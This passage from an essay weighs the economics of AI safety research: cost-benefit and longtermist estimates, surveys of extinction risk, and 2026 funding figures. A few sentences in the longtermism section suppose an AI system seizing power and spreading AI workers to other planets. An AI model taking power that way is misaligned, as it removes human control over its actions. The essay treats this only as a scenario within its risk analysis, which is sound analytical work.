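Both calculations assume the spending's effect instead of measuring it. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar. The thought experiment clarifies the claim but adds no evidence for it. A commenter on the essay *AI Safety Remains Underfunded by More Than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) raises the same problem with a similar economic estimate, asking how much risk each dollar removes. The commenter adds that many people trying to reduce the risk from AI accuse each other of increasing it. In Jones's simulations, the money can be nearly useless but never harmful, so they leave out *H*, the side effects in the earlier formula.

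The value of a statistical life may also not apply to the death of everyone. Economists derive it from risks such as 1 in 10,000, faced by individuals whose families and countries survive them. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that Jones has to treat extinction as the sum of individual deaths, and checks this against spending on the US programme to deflect asteroids. She puts the chance of an asteroid devastating the country at 2.4 in a million per year and guesses that the programme has halved it. Over ten years, this saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation for about $3 billion, or $0.75 million per life. Jones values each life at $7.5 million, which allows for people being ten years older when the danger arrives.

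Chevalier's estimate is rough because her total includes smaller asteroids that would destroy a city, and she counts each one that hits the United States as if it killed everyone in the country. Leaving those out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below Jones's figure. But the low spending may not reflect what people want. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not undertake asteroid defence. She suggests that people may consider extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may find very small probabilities hard to judge. If the second explanation is right, low spending is not evidence that the benefits are small. Other countries also benefit from American spending, which gives each country a reason to let others pay.

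Valuing a single research grant avoids part of this problem because the grant might lower each person's risk by only one in several million. Economists derive their price from risks of 1 in 10,000, and they have to extrapolate to apply it to a 1% risk, where the payment exceeds a year's income. They don't have to do that for a grant, but they still have to assume that many deaths at once are as bad as the same number spread over time.

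Finally, people's willingness to pay for safety is a poor guide to how much money research can use. Suppose each AI safety researcher costs $1 million a year, including computers. Then 1% of American GDP would pay for about 310,000 of them, compared with the few thousand people now working on major AI risks. A field that tried to grow a hundredfold in a year would run out of supervisors and good projects long before it ran out of money. Jones doesn't claim that research could absorb the whole sum. In his slides, he suggests that slowing AI development and concentrating on narrow uses such as medical research could also reduce the risk. The optimal budget for safety could therefore be large even if the optimal budget for research is small.

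### Risk against growth

The spending model takes the development of AI for granted. Jones had asked an earlier question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which is how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The best policy is to go on using it until

value of a year of life = growth rate ÷ annual risk

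where a year of life is valued in years of consumption. For the average American the value is about 6, and the right side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10, so people should use AI until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption.

How long this takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, it takes 40 years, during which people become 55 times richer and accept about a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, they stop after 4.5 years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk. If it shrinks faster still, they accept a 2% risk. The annual risk matters just as much. At 2% a year, the right side is only 5, and the best policy in all three cases is to stop at once.

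Even cautious people in Jones's model accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI would also halve death rates, because they are trading one risk of death for another. Jones chose the growth and risk figures for illustration, and he cautions that the results neither predict what will happen nor prescribe what to do (Stanford GSB, 2024). In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, people would spend very large sums on safety, and in some cases would prefer not to develop AI that transforms the economy at all.

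Delaying AI lowers the risk, but it also postpones growth and possible cures, and some people who are now old or ill would die waiting. Safety research takes money and labour, but if it works, people can have the benefits of AI at a lower risk. In Jones's logarithmic case, AI is not worth using at an annual risk of 2%, but if research cut that risk to 1%, it would be worth using for 40 years.

In the same example, people would stop at once without the research and face no risk of extinction from AI, but after it they accept a 1 in 3 chance. The research leaves them better off by their own preferences, but a funder who only wanted to prevent extinction would have made it more likely. Whether this happens in practice depends on whether companies and governments respond to safer systems by using them more. Lashkari adds that research and delay are hard to separate, since most proposals for reducing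 the risk also affect how AI develops. For example, a requirement to test a model for six months before release involves both research and delay.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

All of these results depend on a probability that nobody has measured. The estimates that Jones and others cite most come from a late 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and adding "within the next 100 years" to the question did not change it. When another version asked about the same outcome as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median was 10%. According to Jones, the mean answers were above 10%.

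Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so its probability can't be higher than the total. The higher median for the narrower question suggests that wording affected the answers, or that different respondents saw different versions. Shulman and Thornley note a similar sensitivity to wording in an earlier survey. The 5% also can't simply replace the 1% in Jones's model, because the model concerns deaths within about ten years, while the survey question includes disempowerment and covers a century or more.

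Lashkari quotes two critics of the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks many of its questions start from the perspective of existential risk instead of a careful analysis of particular risks. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls the survey part of a well-funded campaign by people already worried about extinction. Its funding doesn't make the answers wrong, but both criticisms are reasons to compare the answers with estimates from other groups.

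In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. The median was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Most of the gap remained after participants had months to exchange arguments.

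Neither group is obviously more reliable. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and specialists may have chosen their field because they were already worried. Recent forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. Shulman and Thornley cite forecasts made in August 2021 for four benchmarks. By the following June, results on two of them fell outside the range the forecasters had considered 90% likely. This is a reason to expect capable systems sooner than such forecasts suggest, but it is much weaker evidence about whether those systems would kill anyone.

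Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can have a sound basis for such a probability applies to Jones's simulations as well as to the surveys. Jones chose the range from 0% to 2%, and when he widens it to 10%, average spending rises from 8.1% of GDP to 20.7%. Lashkari mentions ambiguity aversion as a possible response, in which someone who distrusts any single number plans for the worst probability in a plausible range. That would justify more spending, but it doesn't settle who decides which probabilities are plausible.

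Another response is to calculate how effective the research would have to be under each estimate. A $1 billion programme breaks even if it saves 100 American lives in expectation. If the risk of extinction in the next decade is 1%, as in Jones's baseline, the programme must reduce that risk by one part in 34,000. The specialists' 3%, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 0.4% a decade, which raises the required reduction to one part in 13,000. Under the superforecasters' estimate, it is one part in 1,700. A sceptic could therefore accept the superforecasters' estimate and still support the research, provided it achieves this small reduction.

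The case fails if the risk is low enough. If the risk in the next decade were one in a million, eliminating it would save 340 American lives in expectation, worth $3.4 billion, and nobody would know how to eliminate it completely. A sceptic who thinks the risk is that low should reject a large programme to prevent extinction, however good the programme is, but could still support research on fraud, cyberattacks and faulty medical advice, which harm living people however unlikely extinction is.

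## Future generations and very small probabilities

If we count only people alive today, a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths. If extinction would also prevent 100 trillion later lives, the expected loss is about 100 million lives. Longtermists, who think we should be particularly concerned with the far future, can therefore accept a sceptic's estimate of the danger and still support a large research programme.

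### The longtermist calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a classic version of the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Humanity could last a very long time, and if it spread through space, or if computers could support conscious minds, the number of future lives would be enormous. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) reports his estimate of about 10<sup>38</sup> simulated minds per century in our supercluster of galaxies alone. Extinction would prevent all of these lives, so even a tiny reduction in its probability has a very high expected value. Even if there were only 10<sup>14</sup> (100 trillion) lives to come, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save a million lives in expectation.

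Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, apply the same reasoning to AI safety:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century is at least 0.1%. Expert estimates tend to lie between 1% and 10%.
2. Carefully targeted spending of $1 billion would avert at least 1% of those catastrophes.
3. The $1 billion therefore lowers the risk by at least 1 in 100,000, and each $100 lowers it by 1 in a trillion.

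The last step is to multiply by the number of future lives, for which they use three estimates:

| Expected future lives | One way to reach the estimate | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> (main) | Some chance of space settlement or digital minds | 1 trillion |
| 10<sup>18</sup> (low) | A one-in-a-billion chance that humanity settles the Solar System | 1 million |
| 10<sup>14</sup> (restricted) | A million years on Earth, with 10 billion lives per century | 100 |

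For comparison, malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Even on the restricted estimate, AI safety research is 4,000 times as cost-effective.

Greaves and MacAskill run the same test on two other dangers. On the restricted estimate, $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003 lives and $100 spent on pandemic preparation saves 0.02, both fewer than bednets save. AI safety saves more than bednets because the estimates used for it imply that a dollar is more than 5,000 times as effective at preventing extinction as a dollar spent on pandemic preparation. The pandemic figures are deliberately cautious, but they start from published estimates of the risk and the cost, whereas Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI safety. If the risk from AI were 0.001% and $1 billion removed 0.001% of it, $100 would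 save only 0.001 lives on the restricted estimate. They consider that combination unreasonable but admit that this is contentious.

### If creating happy lives has no value

The calculation assumes that a world with more happy people is better, which many people reject. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off. Extinction is still terrible for those it kills, but the absence of their descendants does not make it worse. On this view, the calculation should exclude the 100 trillion future lives, but the argument from present lives is unaffected.

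Greaves and MacAskill reply that some AI catastrophes would leave a large population behind. A dictator who was first to control a superintelligent system could use it to crush all opposition, then hand power to an AI successor with the same goals, and the regime might last as long as civilisation. An AI system that seized power for itself might fill other planets with AI workers, who could be conscious. Research that prevented such outcomes would improve lives that will exist in any case, which is a benefit on most views in population ethics. The exception is the "narrow" person-affecting view, on which two futures are incomparable if different people live in them. Climate policy also changes who will be born, so someone who gives no weight to future people for this reason has trouble explaining why we should keep the planet habitable for them.

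This is a good reply, but it requires a new calculation, which would use the probability of a bad and lasting regime instead of extinction and count the benefit of improving people's lives rather than of their existing at all. This calculation may also favour different research. For example, a method for making AI systems obey their owners reduces the risk that a system seizes power, but it would also be useful to a dictator.

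The argument also needs future lives to count as much as present ones. If we discount them by 1% for each year of delay, a population with 100 million births a year, continuing indefinitely, counts for only about 10 billion lives. Spending $100 on AI safety then saves 0.01 lives, fewer than spending it on bednets does. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount rate like this defeats the argument. They reject such a rate, as do almost all moral philosophers, but only 38% of economists who study discounting did so in a survey.

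Other critics object to adding up tiny benefits. The $100 gives each future person a minute chance of a better life, and some moral views hold that no number of such chances can outweigh saving an identifiable child from malaria. Karri Heikkinen, in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, argues that the conflict between such views and longtermism is so deep that longtermists would do better to argue against the views than to accommodate them. Greaves and MacAskill do so by pointing out that a citizen deciding whether to vote, or a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, also makes only a tiny difference to any other person, yet may have a duty to act. They concede that, unlike the people in these examples, a donor who passes over bednets gives up the chance to save many identified people.

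### If the risk stays high

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts longtermists' moral assumptions but disputes their arithmetic. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that the more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the harder it is for them to claim that reducing the danger has astronomical value. If every century is perilous, humanity will probably die out soon even if it survives this one.

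His simplest model gives each century of human life the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand.

Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, and research removes a tenth of this century's risk, cutting it to 18%. That adds 2 percentage points to the chance of surviving the century. Surviving is worth five centuries, this one and the four expected after it, so the research is worth 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries. If the risk were 2% in every century, removing a tenth of this century's risk would add only 0.2 percentage points, but surviving would be worth 50 centuries, so the research would still be worth 0.1 centuries. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century in either case.

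If 10 billion people live in each century, a tenth of a century is still a billion lives. With Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, the 20% model gives 0.05 lives per $100. AI safety still beats bednets, but by a factor of 2 instead of 4,000.

Faster growth helps less than one might expect. If the value of a century rises with the square of its distance from now, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is worth 4.5 centuries. Removing a tenth of the risk in every future century, with no growth, is worth little more than half a century. What does restore a very large value is a lasting fall in risk. This table gives the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk is 20% for a limited time and then drops:

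| Risk per century after the drop | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The period of danger has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad calls the belief that risk will fall in this way the time of perils hypothesis, and he finds the usual reasons for it weak. One is that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting as a single community instead of as rival nations. But even for a country with only 5% of the world's people, uniting with everyone else would make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important. Another reason is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people care less about further consumption as they grow richer and spend more on safety, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the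 danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology, which is likely to become more powerful.

Thorstad sets aside a third possibility, that a trustworthy superintelligent system could manage the other risks. This possibility matters most for AI safety because, if such a system could do this, research that makes it trustworthy would also protect against later dangers. That research would then be worth far more than work on asteroids or pandemics that removes the same amount of risk this century. Otherwise, Thorstad's argument reduces the value of AI safety research as much as that of work on other risks.

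Chappell (2025) replies in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. A 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01% alone contributes 1.6 centuries to the value of the research, sixteen times what the constant-risk model gives. Thorstad answers in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* that 1% may be far too high. The hypothesis requires that the risk is very high now, that it will soon fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. One can also invent a disastrous future to offset every wonderful one, so a claim about the far future needs evidence to justify even a 1% probability.

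Thorstad is right that the evidence is thin, but the fall in risk need not be sudden. A commenter on Chappell's essay points out that the future is still enormously valuable if the risk per century falls in inverse proportion to the number of centuries. Suppose it is 20% in this century, 10% in the next, 2% in the tenth and 0.2% in the hundredth. Humanity then has about a 3% chance of lasting a billion years, and the expected future is over 400,000 centuries, compared with four if the risk stays at 20%. This still requires a lasting fall in risk, which nobody has shown will happen, but it takes some confidence to put the chance of anything like it below one in a thousand.

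### Pascal's mugging

In Bostrom's thought experiment "Pascal's mugging", an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a fantastic reward. You don't believe him, but however small a probability you give to his story, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Many people conclude that expected value gives the wrong answer when a tiny probability is multiplied by a vast benefit. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

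An obvious remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad mentions proposed thresholds of about 1 in 100,000 (the Marquis de Condorcet), 1 in a million (the mathematician Émile Borel) and 5 in 10<sup>16</sup> (the philosopher Bradley Monton). But the remedy has odd results too. Suppose someone starts with a large, certain benefit and is offered a series of gambles in its place, each very slightly less likely to pay out than the one before but with a much larger prize. If they accept every trade, they end up preferring a tiny chance of an enormous prize to the certain benefit. To avoid this, they have to say at some step that no increase in the prize could make up for a very slight drop in the odds.

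Whether AI safety resembles the mugging depends on which probability we look at. The probability of the catastrophe itself is far higher. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is thousands of times higher than Borel's threshold. The probability that one project averts the catastrophe is much smaller. For the $1 billion that Greaves and MacAskill consider, it is 1 in 100,000. That is about ten times the risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which people wear helmets to reduce. For a gift of $10,000, it is 1 in 10 billion, which is below two of the three thresholds.

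But a hundred thousand such gifts make up the $1 billion. If every donor ignored a chance of 1 in 10 billion, nobody would fund a programme that all of them might think worthwhile. In any large joint effort, including elections and vaccine research, each person normally has only a small chance of changing the outcome. But the mugger's promise would be no more credible if a hundred thousand people gave him their wallets.

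The resemblance returns when the argument relies on the larger estimates of future lives. One way to reach the low estimate, 10<sup>18</sup>, is to assume a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity settles the Solar System. The chance that a $10,000 gift averts a catastrophe and that humanity then settles the Solar System is 1 in 10<sup>19</sup>, if the two events are independent. This is below even Monton's threshold, yet that outcome accounts for almost all of the expected value. The restricted estimate doesn't depend on space settlement, but as Thorstad says, a million years on Earth is plausible only if the risk falls and stays low.

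### If the effects can't be foreseen

A shopping trip may delay a stranger by a minute, change which child he later conceives, and so alter the whole population centuries from now. Nobody can tell whether the result will be better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill think such effects can be ignored, because a good result is exactly as likely as a bad one and the two cancel out in expectation. They argue that funding AI safety is different because it is more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous.

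Cases are harder when there are real reasons on both sides. A safety technique may prevent an accident but also make a system useful enough for companies to release it sooner. These effects don't cancel, and nobody knows their relative size. Other considerations may matter that no one has thought of yet. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a medieval longtermist, who might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, without any idea of what science would later do for human welfare.

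They answer that people still have to act on their best estimates and can set aside some probability for whatever they have overlooked. One response to this sort of ignorance is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and to call one option better only if it is better across the whole range. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range includes an estimate as low as 0.001 lives per $100, though they are more confident that 0.001 would be unreasonable as a single estimate.

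A more serious possibility is that the range includes harm. Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 100,000 and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. On the restricted estimate, it still saves an expected 2 lives per $100, 80 times as many as bednets. If the two percentages are swapped, it loses an expected 2 lives per $100. When future generations are counted, a small mistake about a project's side effects can therefore turn a large expected benefit into an equally large expected harm. This makes cluelessness a weak objection to AI safety research in general, but a strong objection to funding any particular project without investigating its side effects. Greaves and MacAskill add that a funder who can't tell which projects help can fund research to find out.

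### Whose values, and which method

Cremer and Kemp object to how a small group's moral views have shaped the study of existential risk. They call the dominant outlook the techno-utopian approach and say it combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism, the belief that it would be valuable for people to become something beyond human. In a survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also note that Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By his definition, a billion years in which humanity lived sustainably and fairly without major new technology would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, and they suspect that few people would agree.

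They grant that an unusual view may still be correct, but they worry that a few people's values could decide which risks everyone runs, because researchers in this field advise governments and receive money from billionaires. They also think that expected-value calculations are hard to justify under such uncertainty and lag behind practice in disaster planning and climate science. They propose separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, using a wider range of methods, and letting citizens deliberate about which risks to accept.

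Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but agree with part of this. They think the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would have governments demand extreme sacrifices from people today for minuscule reductions in existential risk, which voters would not accept. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem by using what citizens would pay for safety. That answers the complaint about unrepresentative values, but not the one about method, because cost-benefit analysis still calculates expected value. Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the method is most convincing where the numbers are guesses, as they are in step 2 of the AI calculation. But anyone who divides a budget between AI safety and malaria has to compare uncertain benefits, even if they don't write the numbers down.

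The criticism also applies more to policies that burden people who never agreed to them, such as halting a technology or putting a population under surveillance. A research grant from a private donor mostly doesn't do this, unless the research itself creates danger.

### What depends on future generations

The claim that some AI safety research is worth its cost doesn't depend on counting the interests of future generations, provided the risk is not minuscule and the research has some effect. The claim that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on it either. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on present people's interests would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one.

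Ranking AI safety above the best alternatives is harder to justify without counting future generations. Suppose we keep Greaves and MacAskill's cautious inputs but count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Then $1 billion of AI safety spending saves 80,000 lives in expectation, while the same amount spent on bednets saves 250,000. If the risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, AI safety saves 800,000, more than bednets do. The ranking therefore depends on estimates that reasonable people dispute, unless we count future generations. In that case AI safety ranks higher on almost any estimate, as long as humanity's later prospects are good and the research does more good than harm. This supports the view in *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* that giving AI safety strong priority probably requires some concern for people not yet born.

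Future generations also affect which catastrophes deserve the most attention. For people alive today, a disaster that kills 99% of humanity is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone. Longtermists think extinction is far worse, so they have much more reason to fund refuges from which survivors could rebuild, and to study regimes that could become permanent. This doesn't mean that the far future should determine every choice. Greaves and Tarsney note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism and leave open whether a more expansive form is true.

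## How much AI safety research is done in 2026

Gavin Leech's essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) quotes estimates from around 2017 that put the AI safety field at fewer than 100 people and about $9 million a year. Bostrom remarked in 2016 that any one of the hundreds of companies along the road into a city had more resources than the whole field.

In 2026 philanthropists expect to commit about $1.8 billion to the field, roughly 200 times the earlier amount, and the field has more than ten times as many workers. Arguments for safety research that rely on the old figures are therefore out of date. If returns are close to logarithmic, the next dollar now achieves a small fraction of what it would have achieved then. The field may still be too small for the problem. The counts of people and money are rough and depend heavily on what one includes.

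### Counting people

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, of whom 300 did technical research. By September 2025 his estimate had risen to 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. He listed all the organisations he could find using web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated from their websites how many people at each worked on safety.

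This method counts people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses university researchers who make models more robust but call the work machine learning. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing and that his centre had about 18 technical workers, not the 10 on the list. Other entries are too high. McAleese listed 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but one of its members thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks from highly capable AI. The list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 workers in one entry and 40 in the other.

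The largest gap in the count is probably at the AI companies. McAleese put the technical safety staff at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. Another rough estimate, from 2023, gave Anthropic 10 to 40 safety researchers out of 164 employees. Anthropic now has about 5,300 employees, so the same proportion would mean 320 to 1,300 safety researchers. There is no evidence that the proportion has stayed the same, but an assumption about this one company can double the count of technical researchers.

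A commenter extended McAleese's trend to about 1,400 people in 2026. The comment was on lukeprog's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), in which a grantmaker at the funder Coefficient Giving appeals for job applicants. Another Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, because the method undercounts company staff and academics. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, which is consistent with that reply.

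### Counting grants

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

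The figures for the other funders are estimates from mid-2026, and some of them are little more than guesses:

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | over 1,000 | Its own statement |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Guess from $130 million granted so far and a $1 billion plan for all causes |
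| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Middle of its announced range |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | Estimate for a new fund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | First half of the year, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | under 1 | 4 | Its stated plan |

The rows add up to about $490 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Two smaller funds, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, together probably add a little over $10 million a year.

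The $1 billion from Coefficient is defined differently in different sources. In May lukeprog expected about that much in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, plus more from other donors whom Coefficient advises. Coefficient later described its figure as covering technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, without mentioning policy. For 2025, counting its public grants more broadly gives about $400 million instead of $351 million. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of the money in its row is for AI safety research, even on a fairly broad definition.

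Adding up grants can also count the same dollar twice. Coefficient has given money to BlueDot and the Long-Term Future Fund, which then make grants of their own. The research organisation FAR.AI says on its page *Grantmaking* that a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy pays for its grants to academics. Adding FAR.AI's grants to Open Philanthropy's would count that $12 million twice.

Grant commitments can also cover several years of spending. Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is certain and the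 other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The field will therefore spend much less than $1.8 billion of philanthropic money in 2026.

Resolution also shows why funding can grow faster than research. Its seven founders came from two existing safety teams, at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the research organisation Timaeus, and more researchers from both have since joined. The grant may make these people much more productive, but they were already working in the field.

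Government programmes are smaller. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project had £27 million available in February 2026 and made its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about $36 million, less than a quarter of Resolution's grant. Some of the money is private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so adding the full sum to the table would again count some dollars twice.

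### What companies spend

AI companies mostly don't disclose what they spend on their own safety research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company invests "heavily" in alignment and safety, which is too vague to include in a total. In 2023 someone estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture together spent about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, by multiplying the estimated size of their safety teams by the cost of a researcher. All four teams may have changed a great deal since then.

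Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. This category doesn't separate out safety. At that rate, if safety took 1% of it, that would be about $120 million a year, and if it took 5%, about $590 million, which is more than every philanthropic funder in the table gave in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has reason to reassure investors in this way, so the wording is poor evidence of what Anthropic spends on safety.

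Even with full accounts of companies' spending, it would be hard to say which spending counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could record the whole cost as either safety research or product development.

### The Anthropic share listing

Much of the new money that safety organisations hope for would come from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. At the listing price, the pledge is worth $112 billion, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. That is about 60 times what philanthropists expect to commit to AI safety in 2026. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches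 employees' gifts of shares.

Anthropic's IPO gave charities almost nothing. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that the company issued 956 million of the 980 million shares on sale and keeps the proceeds. Existing shareholders sold the other 24 million, worth about $2 billion. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must set the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must wait 60 days before the sale.

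Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. According to a timetable in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first. The timetable predates a late increase in the size of the offer. The founders can transfer their shares in stages.

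The pledges are also for charity in general, and possible recipients include global health, animal welfare and a savings programme for American children. If a tenth of the founders' $112 billion went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. That would be an enormous change for the field. Few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy interviewed by the Associated Press.

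The value of the pledge also changes with the share price. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion. It has since tripled, though no founder has promised a larger share. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce it by $11 billion, more than Coefficient has given to all causes since 2014.

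Stan (2026) makes this point about independent scrutiny of AI in general in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, had projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. OpenAI's chief executive has since said that the company won't list this year.

Safety organisations have lost money this way before. The FTX Future Fund gave or promised about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The cryptocurrency company behind it then went bankrupt, and some recipients had to return their grants. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reports the view that recipients couldn't be made to return gifts of Anthropic shares, because the employees earned them legitimately. Future gifts could still shrink if the share price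 falls.

One advantage of this dependence is that AI companies are likely to be worth most when AI is advancing fastest, which is also when safety research is most urgent. But donors would have a financial interest in the companies that the research examines. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's current safety policy, has said that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review it from outside. Critics quoted by Transformer expect such donors to avoid funding groups whose work would slow AI companies down.

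### Spending on AI as a comparison

People who think safety research is neglected often compare it with the money that goes into building AI. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic has signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of computing capacity, and that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. That annual cost is more than 50 times what philanthropists expect to commit to AI safety in 2026. It covers only one company, and adding the capital spending of the largest technology firms would widen the gap.

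But this ratio doesn't measure how neglected safety research is or what another dollar of it would achieve. Most spending on AI computing pays for chips, buildings and electricity, much of it to serve customers, and there is no reason safety research should need a similar amount. If the companies cancelled half of their data centres, safety research would look twice as well funded by this measure, even though no more of it was being done.

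The spending may also bring dangerous systems sooner, which would leave less time for safety research, and it raises the cost of hiring people and buying chips for that research.

### Is academic work missing from the count?

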